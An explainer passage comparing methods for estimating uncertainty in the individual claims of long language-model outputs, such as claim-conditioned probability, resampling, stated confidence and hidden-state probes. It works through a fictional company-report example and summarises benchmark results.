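The alternatives to "bought" illustrate three kinds of doubt. With "exports", the model would have made a different claim, perhaps about the countries it sells to. With "acquired", it would have made the same claim in other words. Only "sold" would have changed the fact. Fadeeva and colleagues designed claim-conditioned probability, or CCP, to ignore the first two kinds. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes several sources of uncertainty that most methods combine in a single score, including gaps in a model's knowledge and variability in its output.

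CCP is the probability of the written meaning, given that the model was going to make this type of claim. By the definition of conditional probability, that is the probability of the meaning and the claim type together, divided by the probability of the claim type. If each meaning belongs to only one claim type, the numerator is simply the probability of the meaning. Both probabilities are then sums over words. Let $x_j$ be the written word and $x_{<j}$ the text before it. If $M$ is the set of words that would give the same meaning, and $T$ the set of words that would give the same type of claim, then

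$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{x \in M} P(x \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{x \in T} P(x \mid x_{<j})}.$$

An entailment test determines which words belong to each set. It uses a small classifier that takes two texts and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

1. For each word of the claim, take the ten most probable words at that position, including the written one. Models often write parts of words, so the software follows several likely continuations until it has whole words.
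2. Put each alternative in place of the written word, after the earlier words of the same claim.
3. Compare the new text with the original. An alternative that entails the original counts as the same meaning and goes into both sums. One that contradicts it goes only into the denominator. The method drops the rest as different types of claim.
4. Give function words such as "the" and "in" a score of 1.
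5. Multiply the scores of all words in the claim, and subtract the result from 1 to get an uncertainty.

The written word "bought" has a probability of 0.40 and its synonym "acquired" has 0.20, so the numerator is 0.60. The contradicting "sold" adds 0.15 to the denominator, and the unrelated "exports" is excluded. The score is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80, twice the raw probability of "bought".

If the classifier treats "Halvor" and the other years as contradictions and "Valve" as the same meaning, the remaining words score 0.90, 1.00 and 0.50. The uncertainty is then 0.28 for the purchase and 0.64 for the purchase in 2011. The benefit of CCP is clearer when claims are compared. Suppose the report also contains a false claim in which the model was certain of every word except the year, which had a probability of 0.50. The product rule gives this false claim an uncertainty of 0.50, lower than the 0.65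 for the true claim about the purchase. CCP also gives the false claim 0.50 if all the alternatives are other years, but it gives the true claim only 0.28.

The ratio can also hide doubt. If the written word has a probability of only 0.05 and the classifier labels all the alternatives unrelated, the word still scores a perfect 1.00. The same happens if the classifier fails to recognize that two founders' names contradict each other. The score also depends on the direction of the entailment test. If the report says "Denmark", the alternative "Copenhagen" counts as agreement because it entails "Denmark". If the report says "Copenhagen", the alternative "Denmark" is left out of the ratio because it doesn't specify the city.

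### How well it worked on biographies

Fadeeva and colleagues asked four models to write English biographies of 100 famous people, with at most 256 tokens per biography. They labeled the claims automatically with FActScore, which makes the errors described above, and measured how well each rule ranked unsupported claims as more doubtful than supported ones. The table gives the AUROCs. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only closed model.

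| Rule | Mistral 7b | Vicuna 13b | Jais 13b | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

CCP scored highest for every model, although its lead on GPT-3.5-turbo was within the margin of error. It also led in smaller tests with human labels in Chinese, Arabic and Russian. But an AUROC of 0.66 is not much help to someone correcting a report. For Mistral 7b, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of unsupported claims among those flagged, was 0.34, compared with about 0.29 for flagging claims at random.

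The results looked better on the 100 Vicuna claims that people had checked. CCP reached 0.78, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for the simple rules and 0.72 for FActScore itself. But the sample had about 30 false claims, so the 0.78 is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction, and the lead over FActScore could be chance.

CCP gave an uncertainty of 0.82 to a biography's false claim that the birth control campaigner Marie Stopes died on 20 October 1958. She died on 2 October. But CCP made the same mistakes as FActScore on the claims about Van Gogh and Heisenberg. It gave the false claim about Van Gogh an uncertainty of only 0.14, and the correct claim about Heisenberg 1.0, the highest possible value.

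All the scores became less accurate as more of each biography was included. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that models begin with well-known facts and move on to harder ones, and the share of supported claims did fall in longer Vicuna texts. Even the full biographies were shorter than a page. A company report with 200 claims is far longer than the texts they tested, and the trend gives little reason to expect the scores to be more accurate on it.

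They also varied parts of the method on the Vicuna biographies:

| Version of CCP | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.66 |
| Average of the word scores instead of their product | 0.65 |
| Lowest word score instead of their product | 0.64 |
| Function words scored like all others | 0.63 |
| Alternatives compared without any context | 0.64 |
| Alternatives compared with the whole sentence up to that word as context | 0.59 |

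How the word scores were combined mattered little compared with how much context the entailment test included. When the test included everything before the word in the sentence, the classifier found entailment too often, probably because the two texts were nearly identical, and CCP no longer outperformed the simple rules. Performance was 0.02 lower with five alternatives than with ten, and it did not improve beyond eight.

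CCP takes little extra computation. Writing and scoring the 100 biographies took 18.5 seconds with the product rule and 20.1 seconds with CCP, or 8% longer. Using a classifier with 22 million parameters instead of 350 million cut the added time to 3% without lowering the AUROC. These times exclude extracting the claims and matching them to words, which the experiments did with commercial OpenAI models.

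Other tests on long outputs also give modest results. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) applied uncertainty methods designed for short answers to single claims in long ones, using Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. The methods worked less well than on short trivia questions. Bouchard and colleagues cite earlier work that reached the same conclusion.

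Bakman and colleagues had a model write a question for each claim and then scored the claim as an answer to that question, which avoids having to match claims to the original tokens. This generally worked better than scoring the claim as an answer to the original request, especially when they averaged the scores over five questions. However, the probabilities are no longer those the model produced while writing the report.

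### Correcting for length

Perplexity varies with the length of a text even though it divides by length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured how several scores changed with the length of translations, summaries and solutions to maths problems, using open-weight models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Uncertainty computed from the product of token probabilities rose with length, as expected. Perplexity and mean token entropy mostly fell, which made longer outputs look safer. One plausible reason is that later words are easier to predict because they have more text before them.

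Their correction fits a straight line to the scores of many past outputs and keeps only the deviation from it. If $u$ is the score of an output $y$ with length $|y|$, then

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha |y| + \beta),$$

where the fit determines $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Suppose that $u$ is the negative logarithm of the product, in bits, and that the line for claims in earlier reports is $0.5|y| + 0.4$. The claim about the purchase in 2011 has four tokens and 2.5 bits, which is 0.1 above the line. A claim with twelve tokens and 5.0 bits has a much lower product, 0.03 instead of 0.18, but it is 1.4 bits below the line. After the correction it counts as the safer of the two.

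This correction removes too much of the length trend if longer outputs really are wrong more often. For summaries and maths problems, Vashurin and colleagues therefore fitted a second line relating quality to length, and added the part of the trend explained by quality back into the score. Unlike the first line, which needs no labels, the second has to be fitted on examples of known quality.

The prediction-rejection ratio measures how well a score picks out bad outputs, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect. On translations, the correction raised the ratio by 0.09 to 0.18 for the product, depending on the measure of quality, and by 0.02 to 0.05 for perplexity. On maths problems, it raised perplexity's ratio by 0.09 but did not improve the product's. Longer solutions there were wrong more often, so the product's penalty for length already helped to pick out wrong ones.

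Claims probably resemble the maths problems more than the translations, because a longer claim often contains more details that can be wrong. But Vashurin and colleagues scored only whole outputs, so anyone who wants to use the correction on claims should first check how length relates to errors in labelled claims of the same kind. If those labels come from an automatic labeller that rejects long claims too readily, the product rule will look better than it is.

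### Tests with exact answers

The biography experiment depends on fallible labels. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) avoided them in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* by using SALT, a benchmark in which every part of a long answer has exactly one correct value. A program generates the tasks and computes the correct answers. The six main tasks are to multiply matrices, compute another kind of matrix product, predict the output of computer code, derive truth values in logic, write the complement of a DNA sequence, and list all words of a certain kind in a passage. Together they have almost 55,000 small units, such as matrix entries, which form larger lines, such as matrix rows.

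*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) takes a similar approach to labels, with 685,000 responses to science questions. It uses multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, whose final answers are easy to verify. SALT also labels the parts of an answer.

Across 55 models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.1, the product of the token probabilities was best at ranking correct output above incorrect output, both for single units and for lines. SALT uses the sum of the log probabilities, which gives the same ranking. The highest token probability in the unit was the best calibrated score, very slightly ahead of perplexity and entropy. SALT calls this score "maximum probability", a name that Fadeeva and colleagues use for the product.

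Amit and colleagues converted the scores to values between 0 and 1 before measuring calibration, so the calibration result is weak evidence about the scores themselves. The conversion that worked best sorted scores into bins and replaced each score with the share of correct units in its bin, estimated from labelled examples. Almost any score can become well calibrated this way, but the binning also made the ranking worse because all units in a bin receive the same value. A tool can avoid this problem by using the original score to decide what to check first and the converted score to estimate how many errors remain.

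The success of the product also fits the results for CCP. SALT's answers leave no choice of wording or of what to report next, so most of the remaining doubt is about content. CCP is meant to create the same situation in ordinary prose, and the product was narrowly the best way to combine the word scores there too. However, Amit and colleagues did not test CCP, and the order of the scores on SALT agreed fairly well with the order on AIME, a mathematics competition, but only weakly with the order on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

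Even the best scores were poor at finding single errors. When Amit and colleagues compared units within the same answer, the scores' AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.70 for many models. Scores for whole lines were clearly better, so a reader could often tell which row of a matrix to distrust, but not which number in it.

Someone correcting a report needs a score that separates true claims from false ones within that report, and figures pooled across reports can hide a failure to do this. Suppose that every claim in a report on a famous company gets a score of 0.9, and 90 of 100 are true. Every claim in a report on an obscure company gets 0.4, and 40 of 100 are true. The pooled AUROC is 0.77, but within either report the score is no better than guessing. Fadeeva and colleagues do not give AUROCs within single biographies, so their pooled AUROCs may partly reflect differences between well-known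 and less well-known people.

Some of the weakness in SALT may be specific to its tasks. SALT compares units by position, so if a model skips one word in a list, the words after it count as wrong even if the model copied them correctly. Those words may rightly have high token probabilities. This problem would not arise with claims in a report, which don't have to appear in a fixed order. Amit and colleagues found that allowing for such shifts raised measured accuracy, especially in the logic task. They do not claim to have fully explained why lines are easier to rank than units.

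Token probabilities can also become less trustworthy as an answer goes on. In SALT, the expected calibration error of the mean token probability, without any conversion, rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end. A score of 0.9 may therefore correspond to a different chance of being correct on the first page of a report than on the last, and a conversion that ignores position would not correct for this.

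### Effects of post-training

Post-training turns a model trained to continue text into one that follows instructions or reasons at length before it answers. Amit and colleagues compared models trained to follow instructions with models of the same design and size trained to reason. The reasoning models were better calibrated and about 78% more accurate in relative terms, but their scores separated correct parts from incorrect ones less well.

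The size of that loss is unclear, though all four reported figures are drops. The main text gives a 23.3% drop in AUROC, while an appendix gives a median drop of about 5%. The appendix also reports a drop of about 2% when an ordinary model was asked to reason step by step, and about 11.6% when a reasoning model received the same instruction.

A likely cause is that the model resolves its uncertainty before it starts the answer. Amit and colleagues scored only the tokens of the final answer. If a model works out in its reasoning that Halden Pumps has revenue of €310 million, it can copy that figure into the answer with a probability near 1, even if the reasoning was unsound. The token probabilities in the reasoning might be more informative, but SALT did not test them.

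Models trained for reasoning were better calibrated because they were more accurate. After Amit and colleagues accounted for accuracy, training for reasoning had no significant effect on calibration. Higher accuracy went with better calibration among the 34 models that got fewer than 60% of the units right, but with worse calibration among the 16 models above 60%. The second group is small, but it is more relevant to people who use strong models.

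A model can also give one answer a probability near 1 when the outcome is random. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin. Both always answered "heads", with a probability of almost exactly 1 instead of 0.5. When asked to roll a die, GPT-4.1 always answered 4, with a probability of 0.96. A reader can't tell from the entropy of such an answer that the outcome is random, so a sales forecast in the company report could look as certain as the founding year.

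The two studies show that the probabilities of finished models can be misleading, and that training for reasoning can make ranking worse. Neither study compares these models with versions from before post-training, so they don't show how much of the problem post-training causes overall.

Instructions in a prompt can have a similar effect. When Bakman and colleagues told models to be confident and avoid hesitation, several uncertainty methods became less accurate, and those based on token probabilities lost the most accuracy on GPT-4o-mini. Many companies give their assistants instructions about tone, so a score should be tested with the instructions the assistant will have when deployed.

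A cutoff chosen on one kind of text may also fail on another. Bakman and colleagues chose cutoffs that should catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured the gap between the actual share and the target. For the average log probability on Llama-3-8B, the gap on trivia questions was 3 percentage points when the cutoff came from similar questions, but 10 points when it came from maths problems. The gap grew less, from 3.5 to 7.7 points, with MARS, which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for answering the question.

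### Restricted access to probabilities

The product and perplexity use only the probabilities of the written tokens. Entropy needs the probabilities of all possible tokens, and CCP needs the most likely alternatives to the written tokens.

In 2025, according to Toney-Wails and Wails, OpenAI and DeepSeek provided probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens. Toney-Wails and Wails treated all other tokens as a single token, which makes the computed entropy slightly too low. If the hidden tokens have a total probability of 0.02, spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, the entropy is too low by 0.2 bits. This error hardly matters when the model is unsure about a year, but it can exceed the computed entropy when the model is nearly certain of a word.

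CCP faced a stricter limit when Fadeeva and colleagues ran their experiments, because OpenAI then provided only five alternatives. They suggest this as a reason for the low AUROC of 0.58 on GPT-3.5-turbo, but it can explain only part of the gap with the open-weight models. Using five alternatives lowered AUROC by just 0.02 on Vicuna 13b, and the product rule, which needs no alternatives, also did worse on GPT-3.5-turbo than on the open-weight models. Something about GPT-3.5-turbo's probabilities or errors must have made the task harder.

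If a company doesn't provide token probabilities, an open-weight model can compute its own probability for each token in the finished report. Fadeeva and colleagues warn that these scores are biased, because the second model might have written something quite different. For example, it may give "2011" a low probability because it lacks information about Halden Pumps, even if the report has the right year.

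## Does resampling or asking the model work better than token probabilities?

Resampling means generating several more answers and measuring how well they agree with the first. In direct comparisons, it has ranked claims clearly better than token probabilities, but it takes much more computation. Asking the model whether a claim is true takes less computation than resampling, but the results vary a lot with the model and how the question is phrased. Both methods also work with the many commercial models that don't provide token probabilities.

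### Agreement between answers

Suppose a model writes the report on Halden Pumps five more times. For each claim in the original report, a classifier or a language model checks which of the new answers entail it. The simplest score is the share of the $N$ new answers $R_k$ that do:

$$S(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[R_k \text{ entails } c]$$

| Claim | True? | Answers that entail it | Share | Closeness |
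|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden Pumps began trading in 1998 | Yes | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| It employs 4,200 people | Yes | 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| It bought Tolne Valves | Yes | 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Erik Lindqvist founded it | No | 4, 5 | 0.4 | 0.38 |

Resampling assumes that a model will repeat facts it has learned, while invented details will vary. A claim's score is the share of answers that entail it, in any wording. But the true claim about Tolne Valves scores only 0.4, because three of the five answers don't mention the purchase. An answer that omits a claim lowers the score as much as one that contradicts it. With five answers, the score also has only six possible values, so many claims tie.

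*LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats answers that don't mention a claim differently. It takes the probabilities of entailment, $p_e$, and contradiction, $p_c$, from an entailment classifier, ignores the probability of neither, and averages $p_e/(p_e + p_c)$ over the sentences and answers. If an answer never mentions the purchase, the classifier might give 0.02 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction. The ratio is then 0.67, even though the answer gives almost no evidence about the purchase. Bouchard and colleagues found that $p_e$ alone ranked claims better than this ratio for all five models they tested. Omissions therefore seem to be informative, perhaps because models leave out facts they have learned only weakly.

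Zhang and colleagues scored whole biographies instead of individual claims. LUQ's uncertainty scores had a correlation of −0.72 to −0.78 with the share of supported facts across three open-weight models. The correlation for the probability of the whole text was weaker, at −0.17 to −0.29, but that probability is a weak baseline because it falls as the text gets longer.

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, also use the connections between claims. They draw a graph with a point for every answer and every claim, and link each claim to the answers that entail it. Counting a claim's links gives the share again. Closeness centrality instead measures how near a claim is to all other points. In a connected graph with $|V|$ points, where $d(v,u)$ is the smallest number of links between $v$ and $u$, it is

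$$C(v) = \frac{|V| - 1}{\sum_{u} d(v,u)}.$$

The example has nine points. The purchase and the founder have two links each, but the purchase appears in answers that also give the number of employees, so it is only two links from that claim. The founder is four links from it, through answer 4, the 1998 claim and answer 1. The distances add up to 19 for the purchase and 21 for the founder, so their closeness is 8/19 = 0.42 and 8/21 = 0.38, and the false claim about the founder now ranks lower. In practice, the graph also contains the original answer and claims that appear only in the new answers.

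Semantic entropy avoids the problem of silence by asking about each claim directly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, have a model write questions that the claim would answer. The model answers each question three times, and software groups answers that entail each other. If $P(C_i)$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the semantic entropy is

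$$-\sum_i P(C_i)\log_2 P(C_i).$$

Suppose the report dates the purchase to 2011, and the model answers "2012", "2012" and "2010" when asked for the year. Counting the original claim as a fourth answer, 2012 has a share of 0.50, and 2011 and 2010 have 0.25 each, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. If all three answers had been "2011", the entropy would have been 0. The claim's score is the average entropy over its questions.

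On questions with sentence-length answers, semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, reached an average AUROC of 0.79 with open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Entropy computed from token probabilities without this grouping reached 0.69, as did a simple probe on hidden states. The grouping can be wrong, however. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The software counted these as different meanings, so a consistent answer looked uncertain.

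### Asking about a claim

A common method, called P(True), is to ask a model whether the claim is true or false and use the probability of the token "True" as the score. If that probability is unavailable, researchers can estimate it by asking repeatedly. Jiang and colleagues asked ten times. Before asking, Farquhar and colleagues showed the model a set of its own alternative answers and some labelled examples. Their version had an average AUROC of 0.70 on the short answers and seemed to improve with model size.

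The other way is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. Jiang and colleagues tried two versions. In one, the model judged each claim in a separate prompt, choosing from six phrases between "No chance (0%)" and "Almost certain (100%)". In the other, it wrote a number beside each claim as it split the text into claims. The table gives AUROCs for claims in biographies and in paragraphs about varied subjects from the PopQA dataset. The shares and closeness scores are based on ten answers.

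| Score | GPT-4, biographies | Llama-3-70B, biographies | GPT-4, PopQA | Llama-3-70B, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated while splitting | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Confidence stated in a separate prompt | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| P(True), by asking ten times | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Share of answers | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Closeness | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

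When a model states its confidence in each claim while splitting a text into claims, its scores rank the claims about as well as guessing would. This may be because the model still sees the whole text, and a coherent biography makes each detail look right. Asking about each claim in a separate prompt removes that context but doesn't always work better. On a third dataset, built from search-engine questions, separate prompts ranked claims slightly worse than guessing for GPT-4 and Llama-3, though the automatic labels there were less reliable.

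Asking the model for its confidence can still improve on resampling alone. With five resampled answers instead of ten, adding the separately stated confidence to the share of answers that agreed improved the AUROC for every model on biographies and PopQA, probably because the stated confidence breaks ties.

### Training a model to judge its claims

The poor results for stated confidence come from models without special training for the task. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, developed CURE, which trains a model to reason about its uncertainty first and then list its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The training has three stages:

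1. **Format.** The model imitates examples in which a larger model has corrected the confidences, using the results of a fact-check. It then earns rewards for claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning.
2. **Confidence.** The training data are pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidences, and training makes the corrected version more likely.
3. **Accuracy.** A true claim earns 0.4 points and a false one costs 0.6, so a claim is worth including only if its chance of being true is above 60%. This reward acts on the tokens of the claims and leaves those of the confidences alone.

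Training the second and third stages separately worked better than combining them. When Liu and Wang rewarded accuracy and good confidences together, about 95% of the confidences were above 0.9. The reward compared whole outputs that made different claims, so it mostly reflected which facts the model had chosen. On FactBench, a set of requests from real users, the best AUROC from joint training was 0.62, compared with 0.67 for CURE.

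With Llama-3.1-8B, CURE raised the share of correct claims from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact, a set of questions on many topics, and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. Its confidences had AUROCs of 0.67 on LongFact and 0.68 on biographies, compared with 0.59 and 0.69 for token probabilities from the model without CURE training. On biographies, CURE's confidences therefore ranked claims no better than token probabilities did, and their ECE was worse, at 0.19 against 0.12. The two models wrote different claims, so this comparison is approximate. CURE also requires control over a model's training, which most users of commercial models don't have.

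### Comparisons on the same claims

Bouchard and colleagues set out to compare these methods under equal conditions. They describe each method by three choices: how it divides the text, how it scores each part, and how it combines those scores into one score for the whole answer. They distinguish four families of scoring methods. The first compares each part with whole new answers, as LUQ does. The second compares it with only the most similar part of each new answer. The third compares answers to questions about the part, as semantic entropy does. The fourth uses a graph.

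They tested two Gemini 2.5 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The prompts asked for biographies and for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The table gives the range of claim-level AUROCs across the five models, using the best version of each method. They left the second family out of the claim-level results because it needed too many comparisons.

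| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment by whole answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The graph method's lead over simple entailment shrank to at most 0.01, so its extra work brings little benefit. Asking questions did badly partly because small claims often lead to questions with several right answers, such as what Katherine Ryan's profession is. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims and got better results.

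Resampling needs only a few new answers. Increasing the number from one to three raised the AUROC of simple entailment by 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. The scores were not well calibrated, with an expected calibration error rarely below 0.1.

Bouchard and colleagues did not score single claims with token probabilities. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, did, and theirs is the most direct comparison. These are average AUROCs over five open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters:

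| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| CCP | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Token entropy of short answers | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Share of answers | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Closeness | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| IUQ | 0.89 | 0.74 |

Simply counting the answers that support a claim beat CCP by about 0.2 AUROC on both datasets. The AUROCs pool 50 topics per dataset, so part of that lead may come from differences between topics rather than within one text.

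Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification (IUQ) addresses a weakness of scoring a claim by the share of sampled answers that support it. Llama-3.3-70B wrote five biographies of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, and three of them supported the false claim that he is an Irish architect, giving it a share of 0.6. All 11 claims in one biography were false, including a firm, a landmark tower and two awards, because a model that has written "architect" goes on to add details that fit.

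To break that dependence, IUQ has the model write up to three questions about each claim and answer them in a separate session. When asked for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It then estimated how much each answer contradicted the claim, giving 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0. Fan and colleagues define the claim's faithfulness as one minus the average of these scores, here 0.17. Low faithfulness reduces trust in the claim and, with decreasing weight, in the claims after it. The printed formula multiplies the share of support by the amount of contradiction, so a claim without any support would get an uncertainty of zero. The formula is probably misprinted, because the worked example lowers confidence when answers contradict the claim.

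The gain over counting was 0.03 on biographies and 0.02 on LongFact. Fan and colleagues also computed token entropy from the short answers instead of the original text. This entropy score performed better than the other token scores but not better than the simple count.

### Cost

The last three rows of this table come from applying Bouchard and colleagues' formulas to a report with 200 claims and five new answers. The first two rows assume one short output per claim, plus one to split the report into claims.

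| Method | Extra model outputs | Entailment checks |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (product or perplexity) | 201, mostly to match claims to words | 0 |
| Stated confidence, separate prompts | 201 | 0 |
| Entailment by whole answers | 6, of which 5 are full reports | 1,000 |
| Graph | 16 | about 3,000 |
| One question per claim | 1,401, mostly short | 1,000 |

A small classifier can do the entailment checks with little compute. Fan and colleagues used the language model itself, which had to reread every new answer for each claim. That took about 136,000 tokens per topic, or roughly 1,500 per claim if the other models wrote as many claims as GPT-4o. IUQ's questions and contradiction checks added roughly another 1,250 tokens per claim.

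Producing five new answers is the difficult part of resampling an agent's report. If the agent rewrites the report from the same search results, every version can copy the same wrong founding year from the same page. Repeating the whole run with new searches avoids some of these shared errors, but each repeat takes about as much compute as the original run.

### When the answers agree on a falsehood

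Resampling detects errors that vary from one sample to the next. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors and reports that all four types of detection method it tested perform poorly on them. As models get larger, inconsistent errors become much rarer, while self-consistent errors stay about as frequent or increase.

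This limits what resampling can achieve with strong models. Suppose a report has 60 false claims, and 20 of them appear in every new answer, as do all the true claims. Even if the score perfectly separates the other 40 from the true claims, its AUROC is only (40 + 20 × 0.5) / 60 = 0.83. If a better model makes only 30 errors but the same 20 are consistent, the best possible AUROC falls to 0.67.

Some of the results fit this pattern. Among the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested, GPT-4 was the most accurate and had the weakest correlation, at −0.60. They suggest another reason for the weak correlation, that GPT-4 more often declined to answer about obscure people. On biographies, GPT-4o had the lowest AUROC for the share of answers in both 2026 comparisons, but on science and geography it did about as well as the other models. None of these experiments included the strongest models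 of late 2026.

Asking the same model again is unlikely to expose a misconception it has learned, since the answer draws on the same training. A different model is more promising, because self-consistent errors, which a model repeats across samples, often differ between models. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports clear improvements in detecting them when the hidden states of a second model are added, but this requires access to model internals, which resampling and asking do not need.

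## Can a model's hidden states show which words are false?

Hidden states are useful for identifying false words, but only to a limited degree. Probes applied to the hidden state of every token have distinguished false names, dates and figures in long answers from true ones clearly better than token probabilities have. The best of them still missed more than a quarter of the false items at a threshold that wrongly flagged a tenth of the true ones. It is also unclear whether a probe detects the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text or features of the text that would make any model uncertain.

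### Labels for single words

A probe needs training examples with the false tokens marked. Rewritten claims no longer match the tokens in the original text, so *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses entities instead, such as names, dates, quantities and citations. A probe for entities can also work while the model is still writing, because it doesn't have to wait for a complete sentence.

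They produced the training data in three steps:

1. A model answered questions from LongFact and from LongFact++, a new set ten times as large that covers specialist topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Every question ended with a request for as many specific details as possible, which encourages errors.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two labels both counted as false.
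3. Software matched each entity to the exact words of the answer and discarded any that did not appear there. This was necessary because the labelling model sometimes made up entities, such as an investment by a firm that the answer never mentioned.

The instructions were to check whether each entity was correct in its sentence, because a real entity can still be wrong there. For example, in the claim that Halden Pumps bought Tolne Valves in 2011, "2011" would count as false because the purchase happened in 2012.

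### Training on the highest score in a span

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in a token's hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability that the token is part of a false entity. For a token $i$ with hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$,

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the probe has only 4,097 learned values, the 4,096 weights in $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes the hidden states. Obeso and colleagues placed the probe 95% of the way through the model's layers.

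Training such a probe is harder than it looks, because the labels belong to spans and the scores to tokens. In the span "born in 2002", only the last token, "02", may be wrong. The usual training method, binary cross-entropy (BCE), adds a penalty of $-\ln p$ for every token in a false span and $-\ln(1-p)$ for every other token. Suppose the person was born in 2003, and the probe gives these scores:

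| Token | Score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| born | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| in | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 02 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The probe has found the error, yet the penalties add up to 7.7, nearly all from tokens that are not wrong. Training would therefore raise the scores of "born" and "in", which also appear in many true spans. Averaging the scores would not help, since the mean is only 0.30. Using the maximum, 0.90, gives a penalty of 0.11. For a true span, this penalty is low only if every token has a low score.

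Obeso and colleagues combined the two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \omega) \sum_{i \in T} w_i \,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s \in S} \text{BCE}\bigl(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\bigr)$$

Here $T$ contains all tokens, $S$ contains the labelled spans, and $y$ is 1 for false and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside a span and 1 for the others, so that the much more numerous tokens outside spans don't dominate. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1. At first the probe learns from every token, which keeps training stable while its highest score in a span is still mostly arbitrary. By the end, it learns only from the highest-scoring token in each span.

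Using the maximum token score makes false alarms more likely for long spans, because each additional token is another chance of a high score by accident. A true citation with 20 tokens is more likely to be wrongly flagged than a true year with two.

### Results on long answers

Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger probe with adapters, small sets of trainable weights inserted into the model's layers. The adapters change the hidden states to make them easier for the probe to read. They trained both kinds of probe on about 25,000 labelled answers by five open-weight models. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, with the recall at 10% false alarms in brackets.

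| Score | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 (30%) | 0.64 (24%) | 0.81 (50%) | 0.78 (43%) |
| Token entropy | 0.71 (30%) | 0.65 (24%) | 0.84 (55%) | 0.69 (32%) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 (39%) | 0.60 (26%) | 0.81 (55%) | 0.79 (40%) |
| Linear probe | 0.87 (65%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.86 (69%) |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 (72%) | 0.91 (71%) | 0.98 (95%) | 0.88 (65%) |

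HealthBench contains medical questions and MATH contains mathematics problems, neither of which were in the training data. The MATH result is more surprising because the probes had only learned to find false entities. The TriviaQA test, which uses short trivia questions, was easier than usual because it kept only questions that the model answered either correctly all five times or wrongly all five times.

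If these figures held for the report on Halden Pumps, which has 60 false and 140 true claims with one entity in each, each score would raise 14 false alarms. The probe with adapters would catch 43 of the errors, the linear probe 39 and token entropy 18. Using the probe with adapters, a reader would check 57 flagged entities to find the 43 errors, and 17 errors would remain in the report. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use.

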